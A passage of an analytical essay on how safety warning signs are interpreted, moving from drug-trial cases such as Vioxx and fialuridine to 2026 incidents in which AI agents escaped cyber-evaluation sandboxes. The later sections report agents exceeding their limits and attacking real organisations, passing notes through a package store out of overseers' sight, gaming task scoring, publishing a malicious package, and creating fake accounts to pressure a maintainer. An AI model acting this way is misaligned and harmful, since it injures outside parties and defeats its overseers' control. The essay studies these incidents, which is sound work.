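p × H > (1 − p) × B, or p > B / (B + H)

With B at 28, a suspected harm of 10 events per 1,000 would justify stopping only if it were at least 74% likely to be real. For a suspected harm of 100 events per 1,000, a 22% probability would be enough. The formula weights all serious events equally, which is crude because a death is worse than a night in hospital, but it shows why the same evidence can justify different decisions. Nobody had shown that lorcainide saved lives, so B was unknown and possibly zero. Even a modest probability of harm was therefore reason enough not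 to give it outside another trial.

A false alarm can also delay the research that could disprove it. In 2008, MDedge reported a worry that news of the cancers in SEAS would discourage patients from joining IMPROVE-IT, the trial that eventually did the most to show that ezetimibe had not caused the cancers.

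## Who judged the signals, and the rules that now check them

The leader of the ezetimibe trial correctly attributed a safety signal to chance. Hampton's team gave the same explanation for theirs and was probably wrong. Neither had to lie to reach that conclusion. Most of the people who judged these signals had a reason to hope for a particular answer, because they had a drug to sell, a treatment they believed in or an approval to defend. Psychologists have studied how such hopes affect reasoning, and regulators have written rules that leave less to any one person's judgement.

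### Motivated reasoning

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) reviews the experimental evidence and distinguishes two kinds of motive. People who want to be accurate tend to use the methods they think most appropriate, while people who want a particular conclusion tend to use the methods most likely to produce it. The second group still can't believe whatever they like, because they need a justification that looks reasonable. If Kunda is right, a motivated explanation will usually have something in its favour, as the naproxen explanation did.

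Peter Ditto and David Lopez tested how people treat unwelcome evidence. *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, a Decision Science News blog post with the same title as their paper, describes the experiment. Ditto and Lopez told volunteers they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each volunteer put a drop of saliva on a strip and waited to see whether it turned green. Some believed that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper that never changed colour, so the result was bad news only for those hoping for green.

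Volunteers who got bad news took longer to accept that the test was finished and were more likely to repeat it. They also thought of more irregularities in their recent lives that might have spoiled the result, and rated the test as less accurate. Thomas Gilovich, another psychologist, described people as asking whether they can believe a welcome claim but whether they must believe an unwelcome one.

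Extra checking is not always a bias, because surprising results deserve more of it. Few healthy volunteers expect to have a dangerous deficiency, so the bad news was also more surprising. Merck could have made the same argument about VIGOR, because its first eight arthritis trials had shown no excess of clotting events. A fair test of bias would compare how someone treats welcome and unwelcome evidence of equal quality. The experiment also can't show how strong the effect is in trained scientists who spend months on a question and have colleagues to contradict them.

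### VIGOR's monitoring board

The five members of VIGOR's data and safety monitoring board were rheumatologists, gastroenterologists and a biostatistician. Their expertise suited a trial about stomach ulcers in people with arthritis, but none was a cardiologist. In June 2006 National Public Radio (NPR) reported on how the board had handled the heart data. *Allegations of Conflicts of Interest* (2006), a post on a health care blog, relays much of the story. *Timeline* (2007), a chronology of the drug, gives the date of the first meeting. *Most Recent Vioxx Study Shows Merck Will Need More Than Courtroom Theatrics* (2005), a page on a website for people suing Merck, is the source for the detail about the November meeting.

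| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1999 | The board meets for the first time |
| 18 November 1999 | Members discuss "excess deaths and cardiovascular adverse experiences" on rofecoxib |
| December 1999 | At its last meeting, the board lets the trial continue and asks Merck to analyse the heart problems as soon as possible |
| Early 2000 | Merck proposes a closing date for heart events, and the board's chairman agrees |
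| 6 March 2000 | The chairman signs a consulting contract with Merck |
| 17 March 2000 | The trial ends |

The board later told NPR in writing that it could not determine whether the difference came from rofecoxib, from the lack of naproxen's protection, or from both. This was correct, since the trial had no placebo arm. But the cause mattered less for the board's other task, deciding whether patients should continue. A patient on rofecoxib would otherwise have taken naproxen, so she faced the extra risk of a heart attack either way.

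Three specialists whom NPR consulted thought in retrospect that the board should have stopped the trial early. Continuing for three more months was still defensible. Rofecoxib was preventing serious stomach bleeds, and any early excess of cardiovascular deaths did not last, since each arm had seven by the end of the trial.

The board's handling of the heart analysis is harder to defend. Merck first replied that it wanted to wait. When the chairman, the rheumatologist Michael Weinblatt, insisted, the company proposed to count only the heart problems it had heard of by a date one month before the trial ended. Three heart attacks on rofecoxib came after that date. Schnitzer, the VIGOR investigator, remembered the board choosing the date. If NPR's account is right, Merck chose it and the board accepted it, so the date offers less protection against bias than if the board had chosen it.

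Merck may also have known more than a sponsor should. One of its employees attended all of the board's meetings, including the private deliberations, and wrote the minutes. A lawyer for Merck said that her presence did not stifle discussion. Even if that is true, she heard the board discuss results that Merck was not supposed to see. These accounts contain no evidence that she passed them to the people who proposed the closing date.

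Weinblatt and his wife owned $73,000 of Merck stock when he became chairman. His consulting contract offered $5,000 a day for 12 days over two years, and he received a first cheque for $15,000 a few weeks after signing. *What have we learnt from Vioxx?*, by two critics who had worked for plaintiffs, quotes the contract, which covered advice on "commercial and scientific initiatives" for Merck's COX-2 drugs, including market development. It also quotes Merck's guidelines, under which board members should not have an investment in the company large enough to put their independence in question.

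Weinblatt replied that he had exercised independent medical judgement, and that the board had completed its task before he began consulting. The board's formal meetings were over, but some patients were still taking their tablets when he signed. Another board member, David Bjorkman, told NPR that he had not spoken for Merck while on the board. After NPR found documents showing that he had worked for the company in that period, he checked his records and found that he had given presentations for its speakers bureau in the summer of 1999.

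### How Merck promoted the naproxen explanation

In February 2001 Merck told the FDA's advisers that VIGOR alone could not show which drug was responsible. It was less careful with doctors, and in September 2001 the FDA sent it a warning letter about its promotion of rofecoxib. The agency accepted that naproxen's effect on platelets was a possible explanation, but objected that Merck had not told doctors that this was unproven or that rofecoxib might itself promote clotting.

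At an October 2004 press conference, reported in Pink Sheet's *Merck's "VIGORous" Defense Of Vioxx; Novartis, Wyeth Studies Might Help*, Merck's general counsel, Kenneth Frazier, gave the company's reading of the letter. He said it dealt with a set of speaker programmes, a press release and statements by representatives at two medical meetings. He said the FDA had not stated that rofecoxib caused the heart attacks or asked Merck to change the prescribing information. Merck wrote to the health professionals who had heard the talks, and the FDA considered the matter closed.

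All of this may be true, but it doesn't answer the complaint. A company misleads doctors if it presents one of two plausible explanations as settled, even if that explanation later proves correct. The letter mattered more because the drug's label did not include the VIGOR results until April 2002, so a doctor who relied on the label and Merck's representatives might never have seen the other explanation.

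Merck also tried to influence individual doctors. A member of its marketing department compiled a list of "36 Physicians to Neutralize", according to FDAnews' *Vioxx Report Clears Merck of Ignoring Risks, but Slams "Poor Judgment"*. A chart included notes on how each might become an advocate for the drug, such as "show me the money". NPR's *Documents Suggest Merck Tried to Censor Vioxx Critics* (2005) reported, based on internal documents, that the company had pressured independent doctors, apparently to keep them from discussing the drug's possible dangers. Henry Waxman, a US congressman, accused Merck of falsely minimising the heart risk with a "cardiovascular card" for its sales force to use with doctors.

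Merck denied wrongdoing in a letter to a medical journal, *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*. Writing for the company, Heinley (2006) called any suggestion of improper conduct in developing or marketing the drug "simply false" and described the marketing as balanced and accurate.

### The Martin report and the question of motive

After the withdrawal, a committee of six outside directors on Merck's board hired John Martin, a former federal judge, to investigate. Merck released his report in September 2006, after 20 months of work. The report ran to more than 1,700 pages with appendices and cost the company $21 million, according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *'Merck Did Nothing Wrong,' Martin Report says* (2006). Martin concluded that senior managers had acted with integrity, and that Merck's researchers had been wrong about the cause of the heart events but had never tried to conceal the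 risk. He criticised some of the promotion, including the list of doctors, but found no evidence that senior managers had encouraged or condoned it.

*Merck Management Is Exonerated*, a critical blog post, quotes Martin's finding that before the APPROVe results none of the senior scientists at Merck's research laboratories thought rofecoxib promoted clotting. Several executives told him they or their relatives had taken the drug until the day it was withdrawn.

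Critics questioned Martin's independence. Jay Gould, a securities lawyer not involved in the litigation, told the Los Angeles Times (*Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue*) that nobody could be surprised by a conclusion from Merck's own counsel. The blogger objected that the finding about what the executives believed rested on their own word. According to Claims Journal (2006), one of the investigators said that nobody had directly asked team members about conflicts of interest with Merck, but that their professional ethics would have required them to raise any. Martin pointed to the length of the report as evidence that he had not simply accepted what Merck's scientists told him.

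Even if Martin was right about what the scientists believed, he answered only the charge of fraud. Executives who give a drug to their own families almost certainly think it is safe, but Ditto and Lopez's volunteers were presumably also sincere when they doubted the saliva test. To detect motivated reasoning, one has to ask whether Merck's scientists would have accepted equally weak evidence against the drug.

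At a press conference in October 2004, Merck vice-president Alise Reicin cited the TARGET trial of another COX-2 drug to support the company's explanation that naproxen protected the heart, although the trial's confidence interval against naproxen included 1. She dismissed the California study, which had found more heart attacks on high-dose rofecoxib, as "hypothesis-generating". She remarked that it had found naproxen to raise the risk as well, which, if sound, counted against Merck's explanation. She had a principled reason for treating the two studies differently, since TARGET was randomised and the California study was not. She also cited hormone replacement therapy, which had seemed to protect the heart in a decade of observational studies until a randomised trial found the opposite. Her different treatment of the two studies therefore suggests bias but is weak evidence of it.

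The stock, the consulting contract, the Merck employee at the meetings and the list of doctors are documented, and the people involved have mostly disputed their significance rather than their existence. It is an inference that any of them changed a decision about patients. One proposal, quoted on the plaintiffs' website, comes closer to showing intent. It suggested keeping people at high cardiovascular risk out of a study so that a difference between the Vioxx patients and the others "would not be evident". Whoever wrote it expected a difference, but so would someone who sincerely believed that the comparison drug protected the heart.

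The critics had interests as well. According to Merck's lawyer, the cardiologist Harlan Krumholz acknowledged that he and his assistants would receive about $300,000 for working for Vioxx plaintiffs. The lawyer admitted that Merck was paying him and said he would not claim to be objective.

### How well doctors judge the cause of one patient's illness

Removing financial interests would not make case-by-case judgement reliable. Symptoms in patients on placebo can't come from the drug, so they are a test of that judgement. In *Evaluation of the Value of Attribution in the Interpretation of Adverse Event Data*, Hillman, Mandrekar and colleagues (2010) studied 398 patients in the placebo arms of two cancer trials. Investigators who did not know which patients had the drug attributed nearly half of the adverse events on placebo to it. When the same patient had the same problem at several visits,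 the judgement changed at least once in about a third of cases.

Those figures limit how much we can learn from an investigator's opinion. Suppose investigators blame the drug for every event it caused and for 50% of the events it did not cause. Their blaming the drug then has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.5, or 2, which raises a 10% chance that the drug was the cause to 18%. Most events in cancer trials are milder than a heart attack or liver failure, and doctors may judge serious events better. But doctors also have a stronger reason to look for another cause when a patient dies in their care.

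The investigators in the fialuridine trials made the opposite error and blamed the drug for none of the ten illnesses that the FDA's task force later identified. Expert reviewers with more time and data still disagreed about these illnesses.

### Comparing event rates between arms

In 2010 the FDA began requiring sponsors to look beyond individual cases. Sponsors must compare the rates of events that patients' age or disease would cause anyway, and report urgently if those events occur more often on the drug. They must also report when a serious suspected reaction becomes clearly more frequent than the trial's protocol or the investigators' brochure led doctors to expect.

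The change addresses the main failure in the fialuridine trials, which was that nobody analysed the illnesses together. The evidence for the change is largely retrospective. For example, the pattern among the four patients who had a second course of fialuridine was not visible in the individual case notes.

The FDA then spent 15 years working out how sponsors should do this. It issued guidance in 2012, followed in 2015 by a draft with recommendations for identifying and evaluating important safety information (BioPharm International, *FDA Releases IND Safety Assessment Guidance*, 2015). That draft focused on analysing serious events together and proposed a special committee to do it. A new draft replaced it in 2021 and let sponsors choose who performs the review (RAPS, *FDA releases new draft guidance on sponsor role for safety reporting requirements*). The FDA published the final version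 in December 2025 and withdrew the 2012 guidance at the same time (FDA, 2025). Investigators' duties are now in a companion document, *Investigator Responsibilities* (FDA, 2025).

*FDA guidance "Sponsor Responsibilities"* (2025), a statistician's blog post, compares the FDA's new guidance with the 2012 version. Under the new guidance, sponsors should have a safety surveillance plan that assigns responsibilities and provides for regular reviews of serious events, singly and together. They should also review information from outside the trial, such as animal studies, scientific papers and reports from other countries. The sponsor still makes the final judgement about cause but should consider the investigator's opinion. The blog post calls the plan mandatory, but according to the FDA's notice the guidance is not binding, and a sponsor may use another approach that satisfies the law, including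 the 2010 rule, which is binding.

The final version also reduced the need for sponsors to unblind their data, that is, to find out which patients received the drug. Blinding protects the trial because staff who know that one arm is doing badly may treat or assess its patients differently. But a sponsor that stays blind sees only the total number of events across both arms, which can hide a higher number in the drug arm.

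VIGOR had 24 heart attacks in about 5,400 patient-years, a combined rate of 0.44 per 100 patient-years. Topol's group later used 0.52 as the normal rate for patients on placebo. A sponsor that compared the arms only if the combined rate exceeded 0.52 would have left the data blinded, even though 20 of the 24 heart attacks were in patients on one drug. Hampton's team was similarly reassured by the overall death rate in the lorcainide trial.

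A combined event rate can hide a harm even when the comparator is ordinary. If half of the patients take a drug that doubles their risk, the combined rate rises by only 50%. A sponsor that had set the expected rate 50% too high would see the total it expected. The expected rate therefore deserves as much scrutiny as the later comparison, and someone outside the company should see the arms separately in any trial where a serious harm is plausible.

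Comparing rates also requires a suitable control group, which the fialuridine trials in patients lacked. The 2025 version adds advice for small programmes and rare diseases, where this problem is most common.

### Independent monitoring boards

A monitoring board that sees the trial arms separately can notice what a blinded sponsor misses, as APPROVe's board did in September 2004. VIGOR's board had also noticed the heart problems, within two months of its first meeting, but it then let the company shape the analysis. When the FDA questioned Merck in December 2001 about deaths in its memory-loss trials, the company disclosed that one of the trials, Protocol 078, had no monitoring board.

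In NPR's *Q&A* (2006), the statistician David DeMets, who had served on such boards for 30 years, explained why choosing members is difficult. The sponsor or the trial's steering committee appoints the board, and both must agree on its members. People who know the field well have usually done research in it funded by some company, perhaps a competitor. If sponsors had to avoid everyone with such links, the boards would lose expertise, and there were already too few experienced people to give every trial a board.

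This is a good argument against excluding everyone who has ever taken a research grant, but it doesn't excuse what happened in VIGOR. DeMets counted working for the sponsor as an obvious conflict, and thought that speaking for the sponsor about its product might be one. Merck could have found a rheumatologist who didn't own its stock, and the board could have written its own minutes. Adding a cardiologist after the November meeting would also have helped, since by then the members were discussing a problem outside their specialties.

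### Outside specialists who do not know the treatment

In blinded adjudication, outside specialists review suspected events against fixed definitions without knowing which drug each patient received. This addresses misleading event labels like those in Study 329. It also removes the investigator's opinion about cause, because the specialists decide only what happened to the patient.

In VIGOR, the specialists rejected a third of the suspected clotting events, and the relative risk rose from 2.00 to 2.37. The method should raise the relative risk if most of the rejected events had nothing to do with either drug, but with so few events the rise could be chance.

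Specialists can judge only the cases they receive, which also limited Duke's review of the rosiglitazone trial RECORD. In *What have we learnt from Vioxx?*, Merck's critics allege that on 29 December 1999, a week after the board had asked for a heart analysis, the company deleted 21 diagnoses from the list of events for review, including heart failure, fluid in the lungs and several changes in heart tracings. The critics add that some Merck staff already knew the overall results by then, and that the company dated the change 3 October. Heart failure was a harm worth counting because rofecoxib raised blood pressure and caused swelling, though Merck could fairly say that the specialists were looking for clots and heart failure is not a clot.

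The FDA counted serious cardiovascular events of any kind in 111 patients on rofecoxib and 50 on naproxen. If those totals include all the patients with suspected clots (64 on rofecoxib and 32 on naproxen), then 47 patients on rofecoxib and 18 on naproxen had other serious events that the specialists did not review as clots, a ratio of 2.6. These figures can't show how many of those events were on the deleted list, but they show that a careful review of one category can leave an excess of similar size outside it.

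### Outcomes and closing dates fixed in advance

Investigators have fewer ways to explain away a bad result if they state before the trial which harms they will count, until what date, and how many they expect without the drug. Neither the fialuridine investigators nor Hampton's team had done this for deaths.

Merck's later trials show the benefit of planning safety outcomes in advance. Peter Kim, the head of Merck's research laboratories, said in 2004 that the company had added cardiovascular safety to APPROVe as a planned outcome after the VIGOR results. When patients on rofecoxib had more heart attacks and strokes, Merck could not dismiss the excess as a chance finding among many comparisons. The Oxford unit also made its prediction about ezetimibe in advance, and that prediction helped to clear the drug.

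A plan protects against bias only if the people who write it can't see the results. VIGOR's heart analysis had a closing date before the trial ended, but Merck proposed it after the board had begun to discuss the heart problems. A plan also can't cover a harm nobody has thought of. The fialuridine investigators had not listed liver damage among the drug's possible side effects. To catch a harm like that, someone has to compare the trial arms on every kind of serious event.

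## How AI developers first read warning signs in 2026

In the summer of 2026, the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic each found that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during safety tests. As in most of the drug cases, the first people to interpret the signs worked for the company whose product was under suspicion. An innocent explanation was also easy to find, because the tests had asked the models to hack.

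### Cyber-capability evaluations

A cyber-capability evaluation measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws, so that the developer can choose safeguards before releasing it. In a common form, the capture-the-flag exercise, the evaluator gives the model a fictional scenario and asks it to break into another machine and retrieve secret information hidden there. The model works as an agent, running commands, reading the results and choosing its next step without a person's help, sometimes for more than a day.

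To test what a model can do, developers switch off the filters that normally block hacking. They rely on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to keep the model away from real systems. A hacking alarm may therefore mean only that the test is running. Doctors treating hepatitis B with fialuridine had a similar problem with the liver enzyme ALT, which could rise because the drug was working or because it was poisoning the liver.

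### OpenAI's signals from May to July

Many of OpenAI's agents had no direct access to the internet but could download software from an internal package store. In an August 2026 technical report, OpenAI described how agents used this store to exchange messages and later to reach the internet. In July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI staff did |
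|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Left notes for one another in the package store | No response reported |
| By 26 May | Reached the internet through a flaw in the store | An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Gained administrator control of the store during a cyber evaluation | No response reported |
| 27 June | Scanned the internal network | Responders traced the alert to the evaluation, and on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
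| 4–5 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Responders found the compromise and took the store offline |
| 7 July | | Cyber evaluations resumed |
| 8–13 July | Got out through a different flaw and broke into parts of Hugging Face | |
| 19–20 July | | Staff detected suspicious activity, linked it to Hugging Face and began containment |

The first signs came from ordinary training tasks. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that required files from the internet, though OpenAI had not intended it to. The agent tried to reach the internet through the package store and failed. Four days later, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note and added their own.

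By 27 June, responders knew that agents in an evaluation were using the store to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. OpenAI's report doesn't explain the advice to let the evaluation continue. The on-call staff may have had a good reason, so the advice is not evidence that anyone explained the alert away.

Tracing the alert to an evaluation showed who was scanning the network, but not whether the agents were staying within their limits. Agents doing a hacking exercise might well scan a network whether or not they were, so the scan alone has a likelihood ratio near 1. The message board was more informative, because the agents had improvised it. Inspecting the store would have shown whether they were within their limits, because they had taken control of it the day before, and the unauthorised user account that responders found on 5 July probably already existed.

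Stopping the evaluation on 27 June might not have prevented the intrusion, since the agents got out in July through a previously unknown flaw. The decision to resume on 7 July probably mattered more. By then OpenAI had removed a shared password from new work, blocked the vulnerable parts of the store and reported the first flaw to the software's maker. These measures closed the route the agents had used in June but did not address their tendency to look for such routes, and on 8 July agents found a new way to leave notes in the store.

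According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know in early July that the message board existed, or how much it mattered. But one team had seen it in late May, and responders had seen it on 27 June. In the fialuridine trials, too, different people had different parts of the evidence, and nobody had combined them.

The delay may also have affected the model behind most of the intrusion, an internal research prototype that OpenAI had trained during the weeks when agents could use the message board and reach the internet. If doing so helped agents complete tasks, training may have reinforced the behaviour.

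OpenAI later wrote that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. How serious a failure that was depends partly on how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless.

Outside reviewers examined only the later events. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report lists 26 June to 13 July as the dates in scope, while Greenblatt (2026) writes in a post that OpenAI defined the period as 7 to 13 July. Neither period includes May, so the account of the earliest signals is OpenAI's own.

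According to Greenblatt's post, the agents probably behaved this way because within four hours they had found a way to cheat on every task in the evaluation, and they then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept the cheats. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board.

### Anthropic's first diagnosis

After OpenAI disclosed the intrusion on 21 July, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its own cyber evaluations for cases where its Claude models had reached the internet. It began on 23 July and had identified three incidents by the next day. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July.

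In all three incidents, the models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests had left them connected, and they attacked real organisations. Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model in a test, and an alignment failure is when the model itself behaves in ways its developer does not want.

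Anthropic's main evidence was simulation reasoning, meaning statements a model makes, in the text it produces for itself before acting, that its surroundings or targets are not real. The explanation was plausible because the instructions were false, cyber exercises often include realistic details, and in one incident the fictional target had the same name as a real company.

If a model attacks a target only because it thinks the target is fake, it should stop when it learns the target is real. Anthropic's first account already contained some evidence on this.

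| Model | Runs | Its reasoning about the target | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Eventually recognised in every run that the company was real | Continued in all four |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Noted that its plan would be a real attack on the real internet, then concluded that the internet was simulated | Continued |
| Internal research model | 1 | Treated the systems as simulated, then concluded that the target was real | Stopped |

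Four of the six runs contradicted the prediction. Anthropic attributed them to a different mistake, saying that Opus 4.7 had assumed the real company was part of the exercise. The shared name makes this believable, but it differs from the explanation that Opus 4.7 falsely believed nothing was real.

The Mythos 5 run was also hard to explain as an innocent mistake. The model set out to publish a malicious software package on a public registry, and spent much of the run trying to get the email address and phone number it needed to register. Fifteen real systems installed the package. Anthropic acknowledged that going to such lengths fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed about its surroundings.

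Anthropic warned readers against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled incidents, but it expressed "cautious optimism" because its newest model had stopped by itself.

### How the diagnosis changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) described the incidents as a failure of operational security together with two alignment issues. One was motivated reasoning, in which the models may have interpreted evidence in ways that let them keep believing they were in a simulation. The other was a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Anthropic called these findings preliminary. It had not yet established how far the models had worked out that the internet was real, or whether they had knowingly disregarded the signs.

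Anthropic also suspected that flawed training tasks had contributed, especially tasks that a model could pass only by cheating. Automated checks had flagged some of these tasks before the incidents, but human reviewers had dismissed some of the flags as false positives. To test the idea, Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed sets of tasks. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations, while Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. This result makes flawed training a credible cause of such behaviour, but does not prove that flawed training caused these incidents.

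Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) appeared on 9 September, 41 days after the first diagnosis. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now thought that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards concluding that it was in a simulation, and it called the incidents serious. It attributed the thin first analysis to its wish to disclose the incidents quickly. Publishing early let other developers start looking for similar cases, and Merck took far longer than 41 days to give up its explanation of VIGOR.

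Anthropic also found a fourth incident while gathering records for METR. Its first search had missed some runs with internet access, and one of them contained the incident, which dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

#### The same evidence, read twice

Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 each result the model had received from the systems it reached during the incident, without the surrounding context. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled evidence as real in three cases, about 1% of its actions. It described the results as part of the simulation in 72% of cases and did not address whether they were real in the other 27%.

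The 78-percentage-point gap exaggerates the bias. Anthropic asked the copies directly whether each result looked real, while nobody asked Mythos 5 during the run. Mythos 5 also had good reason to start out believing it was in a simulation, because its instructions said so.

Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how long that reason should have outweighed the evidence. Suppose the instructions justified odds of 99 to 1 against the internet being real, and each new result was twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After seven independent results, the odds would favour the real internet. If each result was only 1.1 times as likely, it would take 49 results. The run lasted 1,881 actions. Its results were not independent, since a good simulation would make all of them look realistic, but Mythos 5 never tested its surroundings systematically after reaching the internet.

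#### Changing the evidence

In another experiment, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 just before it committed to publishing the package and edited the latest results to make the internet look more clearly real. The model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of reruns with the edits, up from about 11% without them. It acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of reruns in both cases.

The researchers then added a line saying that the machine was live on the public internet and not a simulation. After that, the model never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

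These results count against the simplest form of each hypothesis. If Mythos 5 had made an honest mistake about its surroundings, it should have attacked less often as the evidence of a real internet grew stronger. If it had been indifferent to real harm, the final line should not have stopped it. The results fit a model that keeps attacking while the evidence leaves any doubt that the internet is real.

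Mythos 5 also responded to reminders about which systems it was allowed to touch, but the effect wore off quickly. It stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder came right before its next action, and in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that a model's own recent actions outweigh an older instruction.

Anthropic's study of the model's internal activity was less conclusive. Using tools that turn this activity into words, the researchers found signs of "this is real" in 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 had described its surroundings as simulated. The tools can produce false explanations, so Anthropic treated this as weak evidence that the model's reasoning did not fully reflect its internal state.

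#### The model that stopped

The internal research model had been Anthropic's best reason for optimism in July. When researchers restarted it from the point where it had recognised a real company, it backed down within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. If every further ten actions gave it another independent 5.5% chance of backing down, it would have done so within 100 actions 43% of the time. If the chances were not independent, it might never have backed down. Anthropic could not tell which was closer to the truth.

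The same model was less biased than Mythos 5 in other respects. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, and labelled 31% of the evidence from that period as real, while a separate copy labelled 66% of the same evidence as real. When researchers questioned it afterwards, it always admitted at least some bias.

Opus 4.7's attacks needed a third explanation, because the model had not mistaken the company for a simulation. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. This supports Anthropic's July suggestion that the model had assumed it had permission, but it had almost never questioned that assumption. The assessment also rated the model's concern about real-world effects as insufficient.

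#### How much the test set-up explains

The operational explanation was partly right. Anthropic still believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been sealed off from the internet. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) reports a later experiment in which recent Claude models looked or went outside their sandboxes in 21 to 32% of scenarios, but in about 2% or less when the instructions described the sandbox and its rules.

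Several incidents also involved models that were stuck. In May, OpenAI's agents had tasks they could not finish without outside files. Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target, and the internal model's target had shut down automatically after 24 hours. The early version of Opus 4.6 attacked real systems after it had been unable to abandon its task. Being stuck may therefore lead a model to look for solutions where it should not.

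Anthropic tested this by giving the internal model a command for ending a broken task without penalty. In every rerun, the model used the command within four turns of finding that its target was down. But nobody has published how many blocked runs ended harmlessly, so it is unclear how often being stuck leads to an attack.

A faulty test and a model's bad behavior can both contribute to the same incident, just as naproxen might have protected patients while rofecoxib harmed them. The faulty tests explain how the models could reach real systems, but not why Mythos 5 dismissed the evidence that it had done so.

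### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also had an incident in July, during a cyber evaluation of Mythos 5. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. After other attempts failed, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer, the person who looks after the code, to accept it. The attack did not succeed. In its reasoning, the model had called the people it was targeting "personas".

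In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether that mistake explained the attack. When a model's working memory fills up during a long task, it writes a summary of its progress and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added statements that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, or that the model was on the real internet. They then let Mythos 5 continue for up to 50 turns while another program simulated the results of its actions, so that nobody could be harmed. They also asked copies of the model whether the attack would harm anyone.

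If the honest-mistake hypothesis were right, correcting the summary should have changed both Mythos 5's answers and its behaviour, but only the answers changed. With about four edits, the model said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. With 16 edits, it still attacked in every sample the researchers observed.

They then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 samples (12%, exact 95% interval 2.5% to 31%). The model followed the instruction in most samples, but if a misunderstanding about the target had been the only cause, the explicit correction should have left almost no attacks.

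In Anthropic's experiment, one unambiguous line stopped Mythos 5 from publishing its package by the original route. AISI's 16 edits had no such effect. The two incidents differed in many ways, but the position of the information may partly explain the difference. Anthropic put its line in the latest result, while AISI put its corrections in a summary that was further back in the context with each turn. Anthropic's reminders about permitted systems also became less effective after a few turns.

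Other models showed the same gap between answers and behaviour, usually to a smaller degree. Six of the seven that AISI compared in this experiment, all except Claude Opus 5.5, often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, so the finding depends somewhat on the wording of the question.

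#### Errors in one direction

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. But a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so it is not evidence either way.

The researchers listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument and counted how often each appeared. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model in the comparison, including less capable ones, so a lack of ability probably doesn't explain them. All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, a conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. If errors were equally likely to point either way, ten independent ones would all favour "simulated" only about 1 time in 1,000.

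This is the study's strongest evidence for motivated reasoning, and it resembles the way Ditto and Lopez's volunteers looked for faults in an unwelcome result. But the researchers knew that the maintainer was real, so they may have been less likely to notice a bad argument for the right answer. They also counted arguments in the models' answers to questions, and their check of Mythos 5's private reasoning found similar patterns but was only preliminary.

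AISI also had an interest in the result. It had run the test and opened the internet connection, so blaming the model would draw attention away from its own role. AISI addressed this openly, writing that better containment was essential and that alignment was only one safeguard. It worked closely with Anthropic and shared the transcripts with METR for independent review.

Anthropic published its own analysis of the AISI incident on the same day, 23 October. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of reruns from one point in the transcript, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models.

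### One hundred scenarios

Replaying a single incident many times can show why a model behaved as it did in that situation, but not how common the behaviour is. AISI therefore built 100 simulated scenarios. Each gave a model a cybersecurity challenge with a stated target and a summary of failed attempts to solve it. The researchers counted how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

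| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given in runs without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
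| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
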